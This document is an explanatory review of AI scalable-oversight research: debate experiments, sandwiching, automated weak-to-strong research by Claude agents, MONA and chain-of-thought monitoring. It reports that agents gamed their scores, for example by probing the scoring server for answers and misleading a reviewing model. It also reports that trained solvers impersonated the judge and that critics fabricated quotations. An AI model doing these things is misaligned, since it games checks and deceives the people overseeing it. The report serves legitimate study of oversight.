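| Four people with model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants worked out their own ways of questioning the assistant. On exam questions, they asked for definitions and separate facts before mentioning the question, which kept the assistant from talking them into a wrong answer. They also reset the conversation and asked the assistant whether each option was true or false, to see if it contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text to find them.

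People and the model clearly did better together than either did alone. But when the four participants' combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on stories. A supervisor this overconfident can't use their own certainty to decide which answers to trust.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, so they could see which tactics worked. The researchers excluded two of the ten participants because they had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. This kept the model more capable than the people supervising it, but also removed the people it was least likely to help.

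Bowman and colleagues treated chatting as a simple baseline and wanted debate and other methods tested the same way. The result supported their existing plan.

### Two null results at New York University

Samuel Bowman, who led the sandwiching experiment, also ran a research group at New York University (NYU). The group had already tried debate on QuALITY that year, without success.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people wrote one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. Reading the arguments did not make judges more accurate. The researchers thought debate might need replies, so they hired professional writers to rebut each argument.

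*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, October 2022) reported that judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals. Either way, judges saw the passages that the writers had quoted and could search the story for up to five minutes. Paying judges to abstain when unsure lowered the figures to 66.7% and 64.7%, because they abstained more often. The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either payment rule.

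The comparison was a hard test for debate. Judges in both groups saw evidence that the two sides had selected, so it tested only whether the written arguments added anything. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical questions.

Despite that conclusion, the NYU group kept studying debate with QuALITY. That fall it was already piloting a new format in which debaters responded to each other and to the judge, and the judge could not open the story. The null results probably influenced the new rules.

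### Debates with live opponents

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the results of the new format. The 19 participants included 12 students from NYU's competitive debate team. Two debaters who had read a story defended different answers to a question about it. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotations. After each round the judge could ask questions, state a probability for each answer, and decide whether to continue.

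The judge's score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued).

A judge who gives each answer a 50% probability and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends 90% confident in one answer scores about −0.25 if that answer is correct and about −3.4 if it is wrong. The scoring rule therefore rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging the debate until the debaters have quoted most of the story.

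The baseline was consultancy, in which a single expert was assigned the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human experts | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy, human expert | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
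| Consultancy, GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Only judges of the human debates scored better, on average, than they would have by immediately answering 50%. Judges in the other formats usually chose the right answer, but they lost points for extra rounds and were sometimes confidently wrong.

Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was poor at deception, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues were encouraged that moving from GPT-4 to skilled people seemed to improve debate and worsen consultancy, since this meant debate might become more valuable as models become better at arguing. The pattern is tentative, because neither GPT-4 format differed significantly from either human format. The two human formats did differ significantly from each other, but only narrowly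 (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the study.

The judges' mistakes suggested ways to improve. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody had a chance to object.

Bowman was more cautious in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk he gave soon afterward, where he called 84% "somewhat reassuring and also somewhat worrying." Even after the debaters had practiced for months, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. He saw no easy way to make the method much more reliable.

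### Training Claude to debate

Anthropic and the NYU group shared a debate agenda that differed from OpenAI's. In their version, the judge reads the whole exchange, whereas OpenAI's later rules followed one disputed claim at a time. The judge can also leave a question undecided if neither side makes a complete case. Bowman's group meant this to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments, a problem Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. But the method cannot answer questions whose simplest correct argument is too complicated for a person to follow, some of which the original proposal was meant to answer.

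Ansh Radhakrishnan led Anthropic's first experiments with this agenda, which he described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models lost coherence over several rounds and didn't respond to their opponents. So he had two copies of Claude 2 each write a single essay about a story without seeing the other's essay. A third model judged the essays without access to the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

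Training rewarded each essay according to how strongly the judge favored the answer it defended. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers. On 500 questions not used in training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, so the essays were helping and the judge was learning to use them.

The debaters became more persuasive, gaining about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, an advantage that should win about 64% of the time. However, judges were not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger, and they were much less accurate when the dishonest debater was stronger than the honest one. The case for debate depends on the truth having an advantage that persists or grows as the debaters improve.

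Radhakrishnan concluded that debate was promising enough to continue and that the most important next step was testing it on more subjects. QuALITY was a poor long-term test because debaters could eventually quote a whole story to the judge. NYU researchers had therefore built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that people outside the field usually get wrong even with half an hour and a search engine. Bowman said in late 2023 that models were not yet good enough to debate its questions.

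### More persuasive debaters

In February 2024, a group led by Akbir Khan that included Bowman and Radhakrishnan reported a stronger result. Khan had been working independently, and the grant record *Akbir Khan* lists $55,000 in October 2023 for computing power for his debate research. Some of the best evidence for debate between language models thus came partly from outside Anthropic, with philanthropic funding.

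*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) again used debaters who could read a QuALITY story and judges who could not. The researchers ran each debate twice, swapping the debaters' answers the second time, so that a judge's preference for whoever spoke first would not distort the results. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without any help. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

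The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model found most convincing. Judges then became better at finding the truth. OpenAI's researchers had worried in 2018 that training an AI system to be convincing sounded dangerous, but in this study persuasiveness helped the honest side more. However, the debaters' main advantage over the judges was having read the story, and judges could rely on verified quotations from it. Quotations can't remove the advantage of a debater who understands physics much better than the judge.

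Khan later joined Anthropic. Despite the positive result, the company did not make debate the center of its later oversight work, and it tested other methods in its two 2026 studies of automated research.

### Leike's new team

Jan Leike announced on May 28, 2024, that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission." He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. This was nearly the same agenda he had led at OpenAI until earlier that month, though without a public four-year deadline or a promised share of the company's compute.

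John Schulman also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024 but left in February 2025. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, first author on OpenAI's prover–verifier paper, joined Anthropic too and worked on both of its 2026 studies.

Leike knew the Superalignment team's results better than almost anyone and chose to continue its agenda, which is further evidence that the team did not close because its research had failed. His choice is weaker evidence that the research was succeeding, since he had argued for this approach for years and had reason to keep believing in it. Anthropic had no such history with his plan, though, and hired him to pursue it.

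### Nine Claude agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026 Leike's group published a direct test of his plan, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). They had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The strong model had to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, the task on which OpenAI's weak-to-strong methods had done worst.

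The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The researchers then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to begin. The agents shared findings on a forum, ran their own experiments, and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, their best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

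One of the agents' simpler methods, which they called Overlap Density, trains the student model on only half of the training examples. The student represents each example as a list of numbers, and similar examples have similar numbers. The method keeps the examples whose weak labels best match their neighbors' labels and show other signs of fitting the student's representation of the data. It scored 0.75.

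The agents did worse without the suggested starting points. All nine soon settled on similar ideas, and the best PGR was a little under three times the human result. Giving them a fixed sequence of steps also made them less effective. Anthropic's own summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), concluded that a large volume of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of good research judgment.

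The comparison with the two researchers makes the agents look better than it should. The researchers were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones, start from the researchers' code, and work far more hours. The agents could also get their work scored as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that this unlimited scoring made the test data more like practice data, so 0.97 overstates how well the method would do on new examples.

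Tests on other subjects avoid most of this problem. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, while most of the human-tuned methods scored about 0.2. Another of the agents' methods scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code.

### Gaming the score

Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the weak teacher.
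- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- Some trained the same method with many random starting values and kept whichever version happened to score best.
- Some used the scoring server to discover correct answers. If changing one prediction raised the score, the new answer was right, and if the score fell, the old one was.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around 10 over hundreds of hours. Anthropic said it had detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

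This is a problem for Leike's argument that people can evaluate alignment research more easily than they can produce it. The researchers did find it much quicker to understand the agents' ideas than to invent them. But the agents still surprised them, even though the researchers had an exact measure of success and small, cheap models. A similar trick would be much harder to catch on a question with no exact measure.

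### No clear gain in production

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its products. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method it tested in production. Its summary calls the method the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and identify it as one that scored 0.78 in the original experiment, well below the winning method's 0.97. If Wen and colleagues are right, Anthropic has not reported a production test of the winning method. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* gave the failed transfer as much prominence as the success, but it relied on Anthropic's description and likewise reported that the winning method had failed.

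Wen and colleagues thought the failure might have come from the simple way they had asked Claude which answer was better. They also wrote that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they're given. The second explanation is more worrying, because a method that works only on the data it was developed on can't supervise a new, more capable model.

### Why the follow-up avoided oversight

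Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in August 2026. They had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

They gave three reasons for choosing these problems. Public benchmarks already measure them, while scalable oversight has no comparable measure of success. Progress on them is slow because people have to propose, run and check each experiment. And this work is safer to automate because benchmarks show whether a fix works, whereas an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed on a task that people can't judge well.

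The third reason is a substantial concession, because a reliable benchmark removes the difficulty that makes oversight necessary. In April, Anthropic had hoped that better weak-to-strong methods would eventually help train agents for tasks that are hard to measure. The August study skipped that step. The gaming in April may have encouraged the change, since Chen and colleagues cited it as evidence that agents tend to cheat, but they did not say it was why they chose their topic.

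The researchers did build stronger defenses. Agents never saw the test questions, another model had to approve their code before training, and a separate benchmark stayed hidden until the end. An agent's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on several benchmarks, so it could not win by improving on the easy tests alone. An agent that closed half the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and made no progress on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33.

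The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The agents also did better than ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven problems that received human submissions. Chen and colleagues did not consider this comparison fair, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

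The fixes may have weakened the models' general abilities. The study rejected methods that significantly damaged those abilities, but its tests could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them.

A monitor flagged 39 (2.4%) of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. Most of the flagged agents had rerun the same training hoping for a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the model that reviewed their plans. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, confirmed each case.

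In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65% on an automated audit of bad behavior, compared with 72% for the released model. This test was much closer to production than anything in the April study. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's scores on that same audit, and the released model had been trained far more extensively for many other purposes.

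### Why the work continued

Experimental results affected how Anthropic and its partners studied oversight more than whether they studied it, and the program never needed a positive result to rescue it. After two null results, the NYU group made debate interactive. When Anthropic's models couldn't sustain a debate, Radhakrishnan switched to single essays. After the agents gamed their scores in April, the researchers hid the tests in the next study. The most important negative result, on obfuscated arguments, led the researchers to accept that some questions would go unanswered.

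Commercial interest explains Constitutional AI well, and it may help explain the interest in predicting which answers people prefer. It explains debate less well, because Anthropic kept working on debate through at least early 2024 without announcing any use for it in Claude. This is consistent with the company's 2023 statement that alignment methods were often economically valuable but did not have to be.

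Much of this research was also cheap. The agents in the April study cost less than many companies pay an engineer for a month, and they trained small models that anyone can download. Students and outside grants supported part of the debate work, and both 2026 studies came at least partly from a fellowship program. At OpenAI, Leike's team had wanted a large share of the company's chips. Nothing public shows how Anthropic would respond to a request that large, so its record is weaker evidence of commitment than it first appears.

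OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2023 that extremely capable AI could arrive within about a decade, yet OpenAI closed its Superalignment team and Anthropic hired the team's leader. Their timelines therefore can't explain why they behaved differently. A belief that powerful AI is close may still have affected Anthropic's choice of methods, since automating research could save time.

Personnel probably mattered more. Anthropic's founders had helped invent debate and RLHF, so oversight had supporters in the company's leadership from the start. At OpenAI, oversight depended heavily on Sutskever, who lost his influence in a week. At Anthropic, Bowman provided continuity from 2022, and Leike brought a second agenda in 2024. The work continued after Schulman left, six months after joining.

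Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from researchers who worked with it. The company published results that made its methods look worse, including the failed production test and the agents' cheating, which makes its account more believable. It has released the code for the April study, so outsiders can repeat the experiment, but they can't check how much compute its oversight researchers receive or how often the company refuses their requests for more. At OpenAI, people who had left or who spoke anonymously disclosed that information, but no similar account of Anthropic's oversight work seems to have appeared.

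## DeepMind's oversight research, 2019–2026

Google DeepMind has pursued debate the longest of the four organizations. Geoffrey Irving brought the idea from OpenAI around the end of 2019. DeepMind already had people working on oversight, including Jan Leike, who later left for OpenAI.

### Irving's team

Irving's group was the Scalable Alignment Team. According to a DeepMind recruitment post, apparently from 2022, it ran fewer, larger projects to make the best ideas work on the strongest models, while the neighboring Alignment Team ran many small projects to find promising ideas.

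The post described three ways that training on human judgments could fail. People might misjudge the AI system's work, the system's real reasoning might be hidden from them, or it might behave well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. The team planned to help people supervise, make the system's explanations match its actual reasoning, and search for rare failures. The team thought each of these efforts depended on the others. An explanation that doesn't match the reasoning may be an excuse made up afterward, and a complete record of the reasoning could run to terabytes, too much for anyone to read without help.

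The team kept one principle from debate, that "agents should critique themselves," but was flexible about the format. A model might argue against its own answer, cite evidence or face cross-examination, and the human judge might get advice from experts. Because human judgment was part of the system, the team recruited cognitive scientists as well as machine learning researchers.

### Doubly-efficient debate

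The proof in the original debate paper assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. The obfuscated arguments problem had shown that a real honest debater might not be able to do what the proof required. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

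The simplest version that uses cross-examination has three steps:

1. One debater carries out the whole task and writes down every step.
2. The other points to a step it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

People often disagree, so in another version the debaters estimate how likely a person is to make a given judgment. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the relevant studies, discard those with clear flaws and analyze the rest. The first debater discards a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If the second debater objects, human raters judge only that study. The first debater wins if the share of raters who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, the second debater wins.

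Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long task, so the final answer must not depend on them too heavily. If every estimate is off by at most ε, the probability of a given final answer must change by no more than K × ε. The number of human judgments needed then grows with K², but not with the length of the task.

With the constants in the published rules and K = 1, people would still have to rate the disputed step about 20 million times (192 × 150² × ln 100). Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than practice requires, so the theorem is a better guide to how the number of ratings grows than to how many would be needed.

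The main limitation is that the first debater has to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For a million lines of code, the debater would have to document how and why every part works. Shah and colleagues wanted the effort to depend instead on the length of an argument that an AI system could check.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting a claim into smaller claims, but gave the opponent an easier job. Under earlier rules of this kind, the opponent had to find the false claim. Under the new ones, it only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true:

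1. The prover breaks its main claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues about that subclaim, in the same way, until a person can judge the question that remains.

Suppose the prover submits code with a bug that neither side can find. Under the earlier rules, the opponent would lose because it couldn't point to the bug. Under the new rules, the estimator can give low probabilities to the prover's claims that the code works. The prover then has to show that a particular probability is unreasonable, which it can't do reliably because it can't find the bug either. An honest prover can respond to low probabilities by supplying good tests.

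The estimator can also defeat a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. The prover can therefore count on winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly.

In a hypothetical argument with 50 independent steps that must all be right, the conclusion is 61% likely if each step is 99% likely, but only 36% likely if each is 98% likely. If a conclusion instead depends on at least seven of ten independent tests being reliable, lowering each test's reliability from 95% to 90% lowers the conclusion's probability only from 99.9% to 98.7%. A prover with only the 50-step argument would lose even if its claim were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because an honest estimator still wins on average against false claims, using about as much computation as the prover.

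An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three coauthors from the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarized the work for other safety researchers. Beth Barnes, who had run into obfuscated arguments in OpenAI's human debates, replied that the technical work was impressive, but she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that split up tasks. She hoped for more experiments and more work combining them with theory. Nobody has shown how many of the arguments people care about are stable.

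A reader of the team's 2024 summary raised a different objection, using the example of an inventor who shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You know this is impossible, but your boss has never heard of the conservation of energy, and the box appears to work. Shah answered that you could break your case into smaller claims, such as that many experiments had confirmed the principle, until your boss could check one. He didn't expect the gap between debaters and judges to be so large that no explanation would help. The reader thought gaps like that were already common between people.

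### After Irving left

Irving was still at DeepMind in November 2023, but he completed his work on prover–estimator debate at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. By July 2026 he had moved to an organization called Resolution. His coauthors on both papers, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, remained at DeepMind.

The oversight work had other leaders. In 2024 the AGI safety and alignment team was led by Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, was its executive sponsor. The team had roughly 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted as a member, and was part of a larger organization under Dragan that also did safety training for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Oversight was one of the team's three "big bets," along with interpretability and frontier safety, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities.

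Under this arrangement, one departure was unlikely to leave the researchers without a manager or a budget. It is harder to say how much Legg mattered, since Shah and colleagues didn't describe anything he did for the team. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel, Brown-Cohen and Shah also provided continuity by working on both of the team's main debate experiments, which it published two years apart.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

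*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether weak language models could judge debates between stronger ones. The study used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about 5 million calls to language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both for the right answer and for a wrong one. The judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 or Gemma 7B.

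Earlier studies, including those at New York University, had mostly used reading questions, with debaters who could see a text that was hidden from the judge. A superhuman system would probably also reason better than its judge. So Kenton and colleagues added questions on math, logic, science and images, for which the judge had the same information as the debaters.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
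| Debate and consultancy | Judges did better with debate |
| Debate and no help, text hidden from the judge | Debate was better for every judge except Gemma 7B |
| Debate and letting the judge read the text | Reading the text was better for every judge |
| Debate and no help, same information, no images | Debate was better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and not clearly different for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1) |
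| Debate and no help, same information, with images | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

The first result is weaker than it looks because the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. The third result was disappointing because theory suggested that debate should be almost as good as letting the judge see everything. The benefit to GPT-3.5 is also weak evidence, because even if debate had no effect, at least one of four independent tests would produce a p-value that low about 14% of the time.

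Stronger debaters made judges more accurate on the reading questions, but the effect was smaller than in earlier studies and less clear on the other text questions. Giving debaters three rounds instead of one made no significant difference. Selecting the most persuasive of four arguments made the debaters more convincing but did not make judges significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues considered this a mildly bad sign, because selecting persuasive arguments is a rough substitute for training debaters to win.

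In another test, the AI system could choose which side to argue. On text questions where the judge had the same information, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time. A consultant, which argued without an opponent, was about as convincing when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so training on the judge's decisions could reinforce its mistakes. With an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. Because right choices were much more common, debate didn't make judges more accurate overall. On the reading questions they were less accurate with debate than with consultancy, and on the other questions only the strongest judge did about as well with both.

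### Whether the judges were to blame

Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good but the models were bad at judging them. Kenton and colleagues suspected the models judged poorly partly because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly. When they had the judges write out their reasoning before deciding, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suggested weak judges might rely on their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

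The researchers also examined 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong, 12 about logic puzzles and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the logic puzzle debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw. Only three of the failures on misconceptions came from the judge's logic or attention, and six involved ambiguous questions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 paper by outside researchers, supports the team's explanation that the 2024 results came from weak models' difficulty with judging rather than from a flaw in debate.

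The team planned to train the judges to act more like human judges. It would then train the debaters through debate and check whether this closed the gaps.

### Training the debaters

Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the oversight group's effort was going into debate experiments it had not yet published. At least some of that work appeared the next month in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether debate could stop a model from exploiting its judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

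The researchers trained a single model as both a solver, which answered competition-style math problems, and a critic, which argued that the solver's answer was wrong. A smaller judge model voted eight times on each answer. If six of the eight votes favored the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, they trained one model with the same judge but no critic, and another on the correct answers.

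| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised accuracy from 72.6% with the judge alone to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached with the correct answers. The difference grew as training continued. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, it almost always inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters most on tasks without known answers, where developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

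The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments, it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will produce this behavior unless developers restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem here, but they might leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

The researchers also tested a weaker judge that couldn't reason before voting and had to answer in under 50 words. The critic made up quotations and accusations, and the judge often believed them. When the solver could reply, accuracy recovered to almost that of the ordinary judge with a critic, although the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

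Another experiment suggested that judging was still a weak point. When the researchers trained the critic on correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They never trained the judge, so the published work omits the first half of the 2024 plan.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss another team's study, which used a different model and easier math problems. In that study, debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false criticisms. It is therefore unclear how much the DeepMind result depends on the model, the problems and the word limits. The DeepMind result also doesn't show what would happen on questions of value or policy, where no final answer can settle who was right.

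### Helping people check facts

Another project tested AI assistance with human raters. Bridgers's talk *Scalable Oversight* (2024) described an assistant that searched for evidence about a claim and wrote a report for the rater. The study was a form of sandwiching, because the assistant was better at checking facts than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers.

The difficulty was getting raters to trust the assistant when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. Raters' average accuracy can rise even if they fail to do this. In an invented example, the assistant is right about 80 of 100 claims, and raters working alone judge 70% correctly, whether or not the assistant is right about them. With its help, they judge 90% correctly when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 80%, but they now catch only 40% of its mistakes, down from 70%.

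Shah and Farquhar reported that showing raters the evidence the assistant had found helped a lot, but that adding its reasoning and stated confidence could make raters trust it too much and lower their overall accuracy. A debate judge also sees a model's reasoning, but an opponent is there to challenge it.

### Removing the reward for long schemes

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes part of the incentive for bad behavior rather than making the supervisor better at spotting it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model can earn reward for an early step because of what the step makes possible later. For example, a model that writes both a program and its tests might learn to write easy tests, because its program will then pass them.

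Under MONA, the model is rewarded for its tests only at the time it writes them. That reward includes the supervisor's judgment of how useful the tests will be later, but it does not depend on whether the program eventually succeeds. The model therefore gains nothing by planning to exploit its own tests, even if the supervisor would never have noticed. It can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as the supervisor can see in advance why each step is worthwhile.

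That condition limits the method. A useful step whose value the supervisor can't foresee earns no extra reward, and the model can still learn to mislead the supervisor within a single step. MONA would therefore work best alongside a method that improves the supervisor's judgment. MONA is similar to Ought's proposal to reward decisions that look sound before anyone knows their outcomes.

### Reading the model's reasoning

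DeepMind's researchers also worked on chain-of-thought monitoring. According to Shah and Farquhar, many people had dismissed it because a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. They argued that this mostly happens on easy tasks, not on tasks the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

The team published experiments that it said confirmed this, along with a way to measure whether the argument still applies to new kinds of models. Shah and Farquhar claimed that this work "meaningfully moved the field" toward preserving readable reasoning. They were judging their own team's influence, though researchers at other companies did co-write the 2025 position paper on the subject with the team.

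In December 2025, Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median estimate was that this kind of monitoring would keep working for another four to five years. After that, the team expects to rely more on AI control, which aims to keep people safe even if a model is working against them. Shah thought that in the medium term, control would probably be the main argument that Gemini was safe to use inside the company. Monitoring and control can catch or block harmful actions, but they don't supply what debate is meant to supply, a reliable training reward for work that people can't judge.

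### Two lines the group cut back

The group's interpretability researchers had focused on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a neural network's internal activity into separate features that they hope people can understand. By 2026 they had tried these tools on a range of practical tasks, with mostly negative results, and had moved most of their effort elsewhere. Some of it went to probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity and now help catch misuse of Gemini. The group still did some work on sparse autoencoders, releasing a new set for outside researchers.

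The group also stopped investing in the science of deep learning, even though one of its projects there had succeeded scientifically. The researchers had studied grokking, in which a network suddenly becomes good at new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. They proposed an explanation and used it to predict several new effects, which they then observed, but the insights had mostly not made AI safer.

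DeepMind kept working on debate despite disappointing results, partly because the 2024 experiments hadn't tested the full proposal, which requires training the debaters. By contrast, the researchers had tested sparse autoencoders on their intended tasks and could use probes instead. Debate had no full replacement, since fact-checking assistance and MONA each address only part of the problem it is supposed to solve.

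The contrast is also smaller than it looks. When the group moved away from sparse autoencoders, it dropped a method but kept working on interpretability, just as it might have dropped debate and kept working on oversight. In the other case it dropped an entire area of research, the study of how networks learn, which had been only a means to safety.

Shah and colleagues' decision to continue with debate looks reasonable. In 2024 they specified the next test before they had its results, and in 2026 trained debaters did bring a modest benefit. This makes it less likely that their explanation for the earlier results was an excuse, though a team that likes a method can always say that a failed experiment wasn't a fair test. The decision would look better if they had also trained a judge to test their claim about judges.

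### From research to production

By July 2026 Shah and Farquhar were describing the field as "fully in the midgame" and focusing more on getting safety work into Google's products. The group had previously avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because it expected them to be poor guides to future risks. It now thought current models were probably similar enough to future automated AI researchers for alignment methods to carry over. It also wanted to be ready if Gemini models soon began speeding up AI research.

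Shorter timelines were one stated reason for the change, but the group had expected to move in this direction anyway. In 2024 one of its members wrote that practical safety work should not be the group's main job while models were not very capable, but that researchers would eventually have to put their ideas into practice.

The shift also changed the kind of staff the team needed. Shah, DeepMind's head of AGI safety, told Wiblin that the team had plenty of ideas and needed more people to put the obvious ones into practice. Changing Gemini to improve safety can harm its other abilities in unexpected ways, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Shah advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic about safety rather than hostile to it, but he added that DeepMind does care and pays for a safety team it doesn't need to have.

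Debate could become useful for these priorities, although DeepMind has not announced a use for it in Gemini. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to rely more on AI judges to train models on tasks without known answers, possibly with each generation of models judging the next. A method that stops the new model from fooling its judge would then make products both better and safer. But debate would also cost more, because training with it took longer to reach its peak and was harder to run.

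DeepMind's own staff wrote nearly all the accounts of this work, and neither of the team's summaries gives figures for the people or compute devoted to debate. Eleven researchers wrote the August 2026 paper. One of them, Harri Edwards, had previously worked on OpenAI's prover–verifier games and had left DeepMind by the time the paper came out.
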